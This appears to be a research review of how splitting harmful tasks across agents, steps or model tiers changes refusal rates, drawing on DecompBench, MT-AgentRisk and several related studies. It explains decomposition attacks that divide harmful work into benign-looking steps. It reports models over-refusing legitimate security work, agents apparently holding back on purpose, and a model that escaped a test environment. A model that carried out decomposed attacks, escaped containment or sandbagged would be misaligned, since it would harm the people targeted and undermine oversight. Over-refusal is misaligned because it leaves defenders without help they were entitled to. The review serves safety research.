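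Suppose a company receives threatening letters in a foreign language and asks a model to summarize how serious they are. An orchestrator might ask one executor to translate the letters and another to analyze their sentiment. Both would read the same threats, but if larger models resemble Llama-3.1-8B, the two executors could over-refuse at different rates for reasons unrelated to how much context they have.

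The large differences between settings in the robot and phone experiments are compatible with refusals of harmful requests sharing one direction, because the direction only describes the pattern that appears when a model refuses. A request may activate this pattern strongly in one setting and weakly in another, as the reduced activity of safety neurons in the phone agents suggests. Maskey and colleagues tested only text tasks and one small model, so they could not observe such a shift.

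### Model refusals, API blocks and current models

The newest broad comparison of refusals is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a combination of five evaluations covering 56 models. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. One evaluation tests whether models still refuse when a harmful request comes with common adversarial techniques, so the score partly reflects how much refusals depend on a request's form.

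The index's scores measure closed models together with their providers' classifiers, but open-weight models alone. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' programming interfaces (APIs), where the classifiers apply, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers. This matches what a determined user could get from each, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out.

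The difference between a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier matters for any experiment that changes the form of a request. A model's trained refusal may weaken when it starts using tools, but a classifier that reads the same text may still block the request. A new format could also trigger a classifier without making the model more likely to refuse. Artificial Analysis treats refusals by the model and refusals at the API as separate outcomes.

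The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right answer depends heavily on context. This makes its scores easier to interpret but probably excludes many of the requests whose outcome depends most on form, since refusals in the planner experiments were most stable for conspicuous hazards.

The strongest safeguards on current models hold up well against changes of form in some areas. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks get models to help with chemical weapons. In results from November 2026, the chance of success in one attempt was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure successful attacks, so they can't be compared with the refusal rates of the robot or phone agents.

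A high refusal rate on harmful requests is also a poor guide to how often a model refuses legitimate ones. In *RefusalBench*, a test based on biology research, nine models refuse at least 95 percent of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3 percent for Grok 4.20 to 91 percent for Kimi K2.6. Two models that look equally safe on harmful tasks could therefore behave very differently as executors in ordinary research.

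### What a splitting experiment must hold constant

Tool access is the first thing to match, because it produced some of the largest differences in refusals. If a researcher sends the whole task to a chat model and the steps to agents that can run programs, refusals may fall because the agents have tools, as they did when models took control of a robot. The model that receives the whole task needs the same tools as the models that receive the steps, and the same permission to use them.

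The system prompt must also stay the same, including any safety rules and any special way to refuse. Otherwise an orchestrator with a refusal tool may appear far more cautious than an executor without one, even if both are the same model. In the MOSAIC tests, GPT-5 appeared far more cautious with a refusal tool than without one.

Role covers both the identity the prompt gives the model and who appears to be asking. In the robot experiments, refusals rose by 11 percentage points when the request changed from an ordinary user's question to a robot's plan, before the model controlled anything. A researcher can attribute the whole task and the separate steps to the same sender, then vary the sender in another experiment.

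Wording is harder to control, since dividing a task requires writing new text. A researcher can reduce the problem by adding a third condition, in which one model receives all the step descriptions in a single message. Any difference in refusals between the original request and this combined message comes from the new wording or the added detail, and any further difference when the same descriptions are sent in separate conversations comes from the separation. The missing-context account predicts this further difference.

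A model is also more likely to comply at least once when a request is tried several times. In Arena's test, the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2 percent of single runs, but it complied at least once in five runs for 68.3 percent of the requests. A researcher who tries several ways of dividing a task and counts any success should therefore give the undivided task the same number of tries. Even the sharp fall in refusals on DecompBench can be attributed to splitting only to the extent that the comparison meets these conditions.

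## What happens to refusal rates when a harmful task is split for one model?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave seven models a set of harmful tasks, first whole and then as separate steps. Six of the models refused about nine in ten of the whole tasks, but only between one in eighteen and one in six of the split ones. The same model carried out every step of a task, so differences between tiers can't explain the fall. But splitting the tasks wasn't the only change, because the steps also had new wording and the model started each one with no record of the earlier ones.

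### How DecompBench works

The benchmark behind this result, DecompBench, contains 253 tasks in eight categories of harm: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audits and evidence, harassment of individuals, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering, and attacks on software code. Audit tampering and financial crime make up almost half the tasks. The agents work with real office software, such as a code repository, a database, a chat service and cloud storage, and tasks involve 2.6 of these services on average. Williams (2026) writes in a university news article, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, that the benchmark is meant to help developers find out how attackers could divide their work.

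*Hidden in Plain Sight* uses tasks designed to be divisible. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram showing which steps depend on the results of others, and used software and language models to turn the templates into concrete tasks. Each task had to be harmful as a whole, require several dependent steps, and be divisible into steps that look harmless alone. It also had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, because an attacker who could finish the task with such a model would have no reason to split it. To check this last requirement, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which neither refused nor completed any of them.

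Each of the seven agents then attempted every task in two conditions. In the whole-task condition, a single request stated the harmful goal. In the split condition, the agent received an average of six steps, one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each step because a real attacker might use a different account for each one. Changes to files and databases stayed in place, so later steps could build on earlier ones.

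An explicit refusal of any step counted as a refusal of the whole split task. Splitting a task therefore created more chances for a refusal, which made a drop in the refusal rate harder to find. The count doesn't separate the closed models' own refusals from blocks by their providers.

The researchers measured completion separately. Each task has about four checks on its outcome, such as whether a particular file has appeared in a particular place, and counts as completed only if all of them pass.

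### Results for the seven agents

| Agent | Type | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Implied refusals per step | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Large, closed | 96.4% | 14.6% | 2.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Large, closed | 93.7% | 16.6% | 3.0% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | Large, closed | 92.9% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
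| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small, closed | 90.4% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Small, closed | 88.3% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0% | 68.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Large, open-weight | 89.7% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Small, open-weight | 23.8% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

For the first six agents, the refusal rate fell by 77 to 84 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rate fell by only 22 points because it had refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks. It still lost 92 percent of its refusals, about the same share as Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Refusals fell in all eight categories of harm for every agent.

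Splitting the task reduced refusal rates proportionally less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 than for the other models. Their size could explain this, but both are also newer than the small closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship of a family whose cheaper members are Terra and Luna, but DecompBench covers neither. The only pair from a single generation is GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, whose refusal rates on split tasks are 9.1 and 5.7 percent.

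Refusing a whole task didn't always mean the model had done nothing. Opus 5 refused all but nine of the whole tasks and completed none, yet 13.7 percent of the checks passed, far more than nine tasks could account for. Either the model did part of some tasks before refusing, as the open-weight models in Arena's test often did, or some checks would have passed without any action. The small Llama model passed 5.9 percent of the checks, which gives a rough idea of how many are easy to pass.

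### Refusals per step

The table's estimates of the refusal rate per step come from the repetition formula introduced earlier, with six steps per task. For the first six agents, the estimates range from about 1 to 3 percent. To refuse split tasks as often as they refused whole ones, these agents would have needed to refuse 30 to 43 percent of the steps.

Because refusals probably cluster in certain tasks, the agents may have refused a larger share of steps than the formula implies. At the extreme, if an agent refused either every step of a task or none, its rate per step would equal its rate per task, which is 5.5 to 16.6 percent for these six agents. The estimates of 1 to 3 percent are therefore close to the lowest values that fit the data, but even the highest value, 16.6 percent, is well below 30 percent.

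The researchers also checked how harmless the steps looked without the original task or the neighbouring steps. They ran all 1,522 steps through three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The models labelled 96.5 to 97.3 percent of the steps as safe, so each flagged roughly 40 to 50.

Those flagged steps may explain many of the remaining refusals. Opus 5 refused 37 split tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 42, so a few dozen steps whose text revealed the task's purpose would be enough to produce all of them. If the agents refused mainly those steps, they were judging each step by its own text, as the missing-context account predicts. They may have had no reason to refuse the other steps, and if the earlier objection about harmless steps is right, carrying them out was not a mistake.

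### Why many split tasks still failed

When agents didn't complete a split task, the cause was usually a mistake rather than a refusal. Refusals account for 2.8 to 32.1 percent of the incomplete tasks, depending on the agent, and the researchers class the rest as capability failures. Misuse of a service or its API was the most common kind of mistake for four of the seven agents, though no single kind caused more than 30 percent of any agent's capability failures. In 57 percent of GPT-5-mini's capability failures, the first error came in the last third of the steps.

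The larger closed models completed fewer split tasks than the small ones. After reviewing the agents' records, the researchers attributed this to overthinking in Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals also contributed, since no agent completed a task in which it had refused a step. Opus 5's completion rate on split tasks was 25 percentage points lower than Haiku 4.5's, with 8 points due to additional refusals and 17 to additional capability failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and refusals accounted for 11 of those points. GPT-5's rate was only 4 points lower than GPT-5-mini's.

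Some of what counts as capability failure may be caution, particularly in the newest models. An agent that quietly held back on a DecompBench step, as GPT-5 seems to have done in the AgentHarm tests, would count as failing. The researchers' own explanation, overthinking, doesn't depend on such caution.

These failures offer little lasting protection. The agents passed 62 to 87 percent of the checks on split tasks, so even incomplete attempts often met most of the requirements. Qwen3-Coder-30B passed 65 percent, although it completed a much smaller share of the tasks. A model that made fewer mistakes would complete more of these tasks unless it also refused more steps.

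### When the conversation continues

An older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, keeps all the steps in one conversation, so the model can see the earlier ones. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to convert each of 365 harmful tasks from existing benchmarks into a conversation of two to seven turns, 3.2 on average. The tasks involve a browser, a terminal, a file system, a database and the note-taking app Notion. As in DecompBench, a refusal at any turn counts as a refusal of the task.

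Refusal rates fell for all six models in the study, but by less than in DecompBench. The drops ranged from 6.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 28.1 points for Sonnet 4.5, which refused 43.6 percent of the whole tasks and about 15.5 percent of the multi-turn versions. Completion rates rose by an average of 16 points. GPT-4.1 judged whether each agent had completed, refused or failed a task, and human reviewers agreed with 93.5 percent of the completion verdicts they checked. Technical errors caused 74 percent of the failures.

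The two benchmarks used different models, but the DecompBench researchers also ran three of their own agents on the MT-AgentRisk tasks:

| Agent | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, split | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% | 24.4% | 88.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 19.5% | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% | 7.4% | 23.8% | 1.8% |

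Refusal rates fell further on DecompBench partly because its whole tasks drew more refusals. But splitting the tasks also removed a larger share of those refusals, 92 to 94 percent compared with 47 to 64 percent on MT-AgentRisk. With 3.2 turns per task, the repetition formula implies that the agents refused 2 to 8 percent of turns on MT-AgentRisk, six to nine times the rate per step in DecompBench.

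The researchers suggest that their own steps contain less evidence of harm. Retaining the conversation would affect the comparison in the same way, because it gives the model more evidence to act on. The tasks and the number of steps also differ, so these figures can't show which explanation matters most.

MT-AgentRisk is also only partly a test of division, because Li and colleagues class 30.4 percent of its conversations as decompositions. In the others, the harmful task stayed in one piece and the additional turns changed how the agent reached it. Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4 percent of the decompositions and 73.2 percent of the others, a difference within the margin of error, so dividing the harmful task was no more effective than leaving it intact in a longer conversation.

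Spreading a task over a conversation can also increase refusals. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, full compliance with cybersecurity requests fell when a dialogue worked through them in stages. Those dialogues made it increasingly clear where the work was heading, whereas Li and colleagues instructed a model to distribute the harm. Whether the conversation history helps a model refuse probably depends on how much it reveals about the work's purpose.

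### Wording, memory and division

DecompBench changes the wording, the model's memory and the division of the task together, with no condition that changes only one. Other experiments come closer to isolating a single change.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested the effect of rewording harmful requests without splitting them. They gave four models 114 requests in both original and reworded form. Rewording raised compliance by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 24 points for DeepSeek's chat model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

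In DecompBench, splitting tasks cut Haiku 4.5's refusal rate by 84 points, eliminating nearly all its refusals. Rewording hardly affected the same model in the other study, which suggests that new wording isn't the main reason for the fall, at least for this model. Wording may explain more of the fall in other model families. The comparison is limited because the two studies used different tasks and different rewriting, and compliance isn't the exact opposite of refusal.

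The size of the rewording effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, the main judge, scored 47.7 percent of a sample of GPT outputs as compliant, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.5 percent of the same outputs as compliant. With Haiku as judge, the effect on GPT-4o-mini disappeared in a smaller sample, but the effect on DeepSeek's model remained at 13 to 16 points under all three judges. People also did not check every reworded request for the same harmful goal, so some of the additional compliance may have been with requests that were no longer harmful.

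Liu and colleagues also had each model turn the reworded requests into a plan, then gave the plan to the same model in a single message. Compliance fell by 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 12 for Haiku 4.5, but rose by 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Writing the plan gave each model another chance to refuse before any work began. The experiment used only 30 scenarios, but it shows that listing the steps of a harmful task doesn't always increase compliance.

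The effect of memory is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues took 70 tasks and lengthened the conversations in two ways, by dividing the task more finely and by adding unrelated work. Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the harmful tasks in both cases, even though it still had the whole history. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* likewise reports that agents carry out divided harmful goals without recognising them when all the steps share one context, and attributes this to safety training that teaches models to look for harm only in the latest prompt. Clearing the history therefore can't be the only cause of the fall in refusals, because models also miss the connection between the steps when they have the history.

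In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied how work was divided while keeping the user's request the same. They ran harmful tasks in a browser, on a desktop and in a coding environment, first with a single GPT-4o agent and then with several copies of GPT-4o. In the multi-agent setups, an orchestrator received the request and passed work either to one executor or to several specialists, each with only some of the tools. The table combines refusals by the orchestrator and the executors.

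| Environment | Single agent | One executor | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 100 tasks | 76% | 94% | 42% | 47% |
| Coding, 160 tasks | 87% | 65% | 50% | 58% |
| Desktop, 44 tasks | 77% | 91% | 86% | 84% |

Delegating to one executor raised refusals in the browser and on the desktop but lowered them in the coding environment. Delegating to specialists lowered refusals in two of the three environments. In the browser tasks, almost all of the change came from the orchestrator, which refused 75 percent of tasks when it worked alone and 40 percent when it had two specialists. The orchestrator had the full request both times, so missing context can't explain the drop. The delegating role seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to refuse, much as access to tools did in the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues.

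In the coding tasks, the executors refused some harmful work that the orchestrator had accepted. With two specialists as executors, the orchestrator refused only 14 percent of the tasks, but the specialists refused another 36 percent. An ordinary orchestrator has no particular reason to hide the purpose of a step, so its briefs may contain more evidence of harm than DecompBench's steps do.

Hagag and colleagues also gave the four specialists a shared record of every agent's actions and reasoning. If lost history had caused the fall in refusals, the shared record should have reversed it. Refusals changed by no more than about 2 points in the browser and on the desktop, and fell by 8 points in the coding environment. In an online summary of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the researchers write that their results are consistent with risk depending on how much of the goal each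 agent sees, but that they can't yet separate this from other differences between the environments.

The newer GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, an old model, in the same tests. It completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding tasks. Yet the even newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed 48 percent of the split tasks in DecompBench. The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o divided the DecompBench tasks beforehand, and the tested agent never received the original request. In the tests by Hagag and colleagues, a copy of the tested model received the whole request and could refuse it.

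Some models resist splitting even when the pieces arrive through separate channels. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* describes an experiment that distributed harmful queries across files and sub-agents, with five models and 11 conditions. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted in every condition. Gemma 4 became more compliant when a single agent read all the pieces but hardly complied when sub-agents read them, while DeepSeek V3.2 was vulnerable in one sub-agent condition.

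These experiments suggest that rewording probably doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals in DecompBench, but they don't separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of clearing the history. Separating the two would require the test described earlier, in which the model receives the same steps but keeps the whole history.

### How solid is the measurement?

The fall in refusals is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers ran the three small agents three times each and the four large ones once. The small agents' refusal rates had a standard deviation of at most 5.1 points between runs, while splitting the task lowered the rate by at least 77 points in the six strict agents. Smaller differences are less certain. Haiku 4.5's refusal rate on split tasks had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the 2-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were run once each,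 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o judges about a quarter of the checks behind the completion figures, and fixed rules decide the rest. In a sample of 150, GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers 91 percent of the time. A task counts as complete only if every check passes, so one wrong judgement can change its result. GPT-4o also wrote the task descriptions and divided the tasks, so any weakness in how it understands the tasks could affect the descriptions, the division and the judging.

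The evidence that the steps are benign is weaker than the guard models' figures suggest. A human annotator agreed with the guard models on 95 to 99 percent of 150 steps, but about 97 percent of steps were labelled benign, so labelling every step benign would score nearly as well. The sample probably contained only four or five flagged steps, too few to show whether the guard models can recognise a harmful one.

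DecompBench's tasks were also designed to be divisible, so its results may overstate the effect of splitting harmful tasks in general. They show how agents respond when an attacker has found a good way to divide the work. But the attacker need not be especially skilled. When four security specialists divided 100 tasks by hand for Li and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 39 to 93 percent. Automated splits of another 100 tasks raised it from 44 to 88 percent.

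The most important omission is a set of legitimate tasks matched to the harmful tasks that were split. Li and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 170 benign tasks and found no refusals, but those were general tasks. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a closer control, in which every harmful MT-AgentRisk conversation has a benign partner that uses the same tools.

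DecompBench has no such partners, so its remaining refusals are hard to interpret. Haiku 4.5 refused 6.2 percent of the split harmful tasks. If it also refuses 6 percent of honest six-step jobs in the same software, it has lost almost all ability to tell the two apart, but if it refuses none of them, it still recognises some harmful tasks from their pieces.

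## Does delegation make models refuse legitimate work?

In Quesma's August 2026 test, three security tasks failed whenever one Claude model delegated them to another. This is the most direct evidence on whether splitting a task also makes models refuse legitimate work.

### Three tasks that failed every time

Quesma tested a team of four Claude models in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in an isolated terminal. Fable 5 planned and delegated, with instructions never to edit files itself. Opus 5 edited files and ran commands, Haiku 4.5 gathered information, and Sonnet 5 reviewed the work. The team attempted each task five times and succeeded in 78 percent of the 445 attempts.

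Safeguards stopped three tasks on all five attempts: finding a leaked secret, recovering a password, and a task about a filter that removes scripts from web pages. Each time, Claude Code reported that it couldn't respond with Opus 5 and suggested rephrasing the request or changing the model. These 15 attempts were about 15 percent of the team's failures, so most failures had other causes.

Opus 5 then solved the three tasks in all six runs when given them in an ordinary Claude Code session without an orchestrator. To check whether Opus 5 was simply more cautious than its predecessor, the tester also ran Opus 4.8 in the delegated setup, where it behaved the same way as Opus 5.

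Repeated runs of one task tend to end alike, so 0 in 15 against 6 in 6 is closer to a result on three tasks than on 21 runs. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation than it would be with 21 independent runs, where such a difference would be very unlikely. The author also ran direct sessions only for tasks that had failed when delegated, so the comparison would have missed any task that is blocked when a user asks but allowed when an orchestrator passes it on. Estimating how often delegation causes blocks would require running all the benchmark's security tasks both ways.

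The filter task, one of the three, may also be less innocent than it sounds. Quesma describes it as blocking a malicious script, but Letta's *break-filter-js-from-html*, an agent guide named after the task, says the goal is to get a script past the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the requests that its classifiers may flag, and secure coding and scanning source code for vulnerabilities as permitted work. By that standard, it is surprising that the direct runs of the filter task succeeded.

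### Which safeguard stopped the tasks?

The evidence suggests that a classifier blocked the attempts, rather than Opus 5 declining them. The blocked attempts ended in one turn and cost nothing. When a model declines a request, it writes a reply that the user pays for, but Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that its cybersecurity classifier stops before the model has written anything. Repetition is also an unlikely cause, because the attempts were blocked before the team had gone through a long series of checks.

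It is less clear which model's request the classifier stopped. If "one turn, at zero cost" describes the whole attempt, the block came before any delegation, because Fable 5 can't read a task and write a brief for free. Fable 5 was prone to such blocks. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Quesma's direct runs removed both Fable 5 and the delegation, so they can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

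The error messages support the other reading, that the executor's request was the problem. They named Opus 5, and Anthropic says Claude Code's safeguard messages name the model that declined or flagged the request.

However, a block on the executor shouldn't have ended the attempt so quickly. Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that when a cybersecurity classifier flags a subagent's request to Opus 5, Claude Code normally reruns the request on Opus 4.8. The first version of Claude Code to support Opus 5 included this feature, so Quesma's team probably had it. If no fallback model is available, the orchestrator receives an error and needs at least one more turn to handle it. Neither reading fits every detail in the post.

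Fallback also complicates both comparisons. If the delegated requests had already moved to Opus 4.8 and failed there, the author's separate check with Opus 4.8 adds little. In the direct runs, Claude Code could have switched a flagged session to Opus 4.8, which then finished the task. The post doesn't mention a switch, but the session records would show any that occurred. The API's response includes the name of the model that answered and usually the kind of classifier that flagged the request. A brief in the records would prove that Fable 5 had got as far as delegating.

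### Controls that would separate the causes

If the records contain a brief, a researcher could test it with two controls. In the first, a person sends the orchestrator's brief, word for word, to Opus 5 in an ordinary session with the same files and tools. In the second, the orchestrator passes on the original task text unchanged. A third control, giving the original task to Fable 5 alone, would show whether the orchestrator was the one blocked. Automatic fallback should be off throughout, so that a switch of models can't hide a block.

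| Cause of the blocks | Person sends the brief | Orchestrator passes on the original text | Fable 5 works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief's wording or missing context | Blocked | Solved | Solved |
| Something else in the delegated session | Solved | Blocked | Solved |
| A classifier on Fable 5's own request | No brief to send | Blocked | Blocked |

The first two controls can't show whether missing context or new wording caused the block, because the brief differs from the original task in both ways. A researcher could test this by adding the original text to the brief. If the block disappears, missing context was the cause. If it persists, some phrase in the brief is probably responsible.

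The project's standing instructions could be the "something else" in the delegated session. Anthropic warns that such instructions can trigger a classifier on a session's first request, before the user has asked for anything unusual. Quesma's instruction file only described the team, but it gave Haiku 4.5 the job of "reconnaissance", which security specialists use to mean the first stage of an attack. The same file accompanied the other 86 tasks, for which the post reports no blocks, so it could at most have helped trigger blocks on tasks that already looked suspicious. Keeping the file in place during the direct runs would test this.

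Running each of the three tasks five times under each of the three controls would take 45 runs and cost about $120, based on the test's average cost per attempt.

### Other reports of refused subagents

Quesma's test remains the only direct evidence that delegation makes safeguards stop legitimate work. Users have reported other refusals by subagents, but none of these reports compares the same task with and without delegation, and some suggest other causes.

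The closest parallel comes from Antigravity, Google's coding agent. In a forum post, *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a user describes asking the main agent to have a subagent look for bugs, edge cases and security issues in the user's own web code. The subagent started and then declined, saying its guidelines forbid looking for vulnerabilities in "concrete targets". It gave this reason in its own words, so the model itself probably refused. The main agent had accepted the same job, which fits the missing-context account, but it only had to pass the job on and might also have refused if it had done the review itself.

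Pico (2026), in *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code*, describes a developer who started five Opus 4.7 subagents in Claude Code to reorganise parts of an open-source project. Three of them refused to write any code because of a reminder that Claude Code added to every file they read. The reminder was meant to stop them from improving malware, but it was worded as an instruction to refuse to improve "the code", without specifying which code. An agent working alone would have received the same reminder. Delegation may have made it harder for the subagents to see that the reminder didn't apply, or it may only have created five separate chances to misread it.

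Some refusals have nothing to do with misuse. In *Subagents that are configured as read-only fail to start*, users of the coding tool Cursor report that subagents returned a refusal whenever a read-only setting was on. Three kinds of subagent, including one for security work, ran normally with the setting off. A software fault explains this pattern better than a safeguard does.

Agents also refuse legitimate security work when no subagent is clearly involved. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete a security review of the authors' own open-source program. An orchestrator may therefore be no more willing than its executors to do security work.

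### Over-refusal in defensive security

Models refuse some legitimate security requests even without delegation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. These models are old, and the researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

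Refusal rates by type of request are more useful. Models refused 43.8 percent of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

Models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of other requests. Students may simply have mentioned authorisation when asking for riskier things. But when the researchers removed the mention and kept the task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, which suggests that the mention itself caused some of the refusals. The highest rate in the study, 50 percent for requests with both attack terms and a claim of authorisation, deserves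 less weight because the published percentages imply that it rests on only about ten requests.

This counts against the idea that Quesma's tasks failed because the briefs left out reassuring context. If claims of authorisation make a model stricter, as they also did for Opus 5.5 in the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, a brief that omits them should be refused less often. The content that remains in the brief may matter more than the missing context. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of a request's overall meaning, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. They conclude that the models were responding to how closely a request resembled harmful ones. A full benchmark task contains a lot of harmless technical detail, so a brief that reduces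 it to "find the secret" could resemble an attacker's request more closely, even if the original never mentioned permission.

Campbell and colleagues expect over-refusal to do more harm when agents do the work, because a person can rephrase a question while an agent may fail without anyone noticing. They didn't test agents, but suppose the refusal rates they measured applied to an agent that must analyse malware and then harden the system after a break-in. The agent would meet at least one refusal in 63 percent of cases if refusals at the two steps were independent, and in 44 percent if they overlapped as much as possible.

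Researchers disagree about what a safeguard should look at instead. Campbell and colleagues want models to use more of the conversation to reason about the user's intent and authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical substance of the request and giving little weight to stated intent. Each request would be rated on five points: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make similar requests.

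The second approach has a practical advantage for delegated work because an executor can always examine the step itself, even when the brief omits information about the user. If the brief preserved the technical substance, the executor should make the same decision whether the step came from a person or an orchestrator. Linder and colleagues also criticise existing policies for being unreliable when users split up their requests, but judging each piece by its content wouldn't catch the fraud in the invoice example either.

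### What refusals cost defenders

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that safeguards are now a serious burden for people who defend computer systems. The "safety penalty" is the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as making disguised malware readable or explaining how an exploit works. They then have to do the work by hand, possibly while an attack is under way. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing models that don't refuse.

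Bianco's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the company's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and completed the analysis, but with a delay. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to make such a switch during a crisis.

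The example shows that over-refusal can delay an urgent defence, but Bianco doesn't say by how much or suggest that delegation played a part. The broader claim that over-refusal hinders defenders but not attackers depends on how good the unrestricted models are. Bianco believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but to the extent that they haven't, safeguards on the strongest models still deny attackers something useful.

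Delegation can add to the penalty even if it doesn't make blocks more frequent, because recovering from a block is harder in a subagent. In the main conversation, a Claude Code user can choose to be asked when a classifier flags a request, then edit it and try again. A subagent never pauses to ask. In current versions, with that setting on, a flagged subagent fails and leaves the orchestrator to deal with the unfinished step. Older versions were worse because they passed the text of an API error to the orchestrator as if it were the subagent's result, so an orchestrator could have mistaken a failed step for a finished one. Campbell and colleagues warn about a similar unnoticed failure.

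Bianco recommends that organisations monitor how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. A team that delegates would need to record refusals separately for each agent, since an orchestrator may work around a blocked step and still deliver an answer.

Defenders can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on security work. The program doesn't yet cover Opus 5.5. Because the approval belongs to the organisation, it should extend to a subagent's requests even when the brief omits who authorised the work.

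The safeguards have changed since Quesma's test. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, would intervene around 60 percent less often per Claude Code session than those on Fable 5. Replacing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as the orchestrator might let the same team complete some of the three tasks if a classifier on Fable 5 caused Quesma's blocks. If the classifier on Opus 5 caused them, the change would help only if Fable 5.1 also wrote better briefs.

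## What changes when the steps go to models of different tiers?

Anthropic's most capable publicly available model also has the company's strictest safeguards. Giving a step to a cheaper model can therefore change whether a safeguard stops it, even if the text stays the same. Capability also changes with the tier, so the first cases to consider are those where the model is the same and only the safeguards differ.

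### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with a new set of classifiers and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. At the launch, it also announced a version for approved biologists that keeps the cybersecurity classifiers but drops those for biology and chemistry. The company has kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model.

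The difference is large where the classifiers apply and small elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests of offensive security skills, Fable 5 made no progress when its classifiers blocked requests outright, but without them it was the strongest model the company had tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents.

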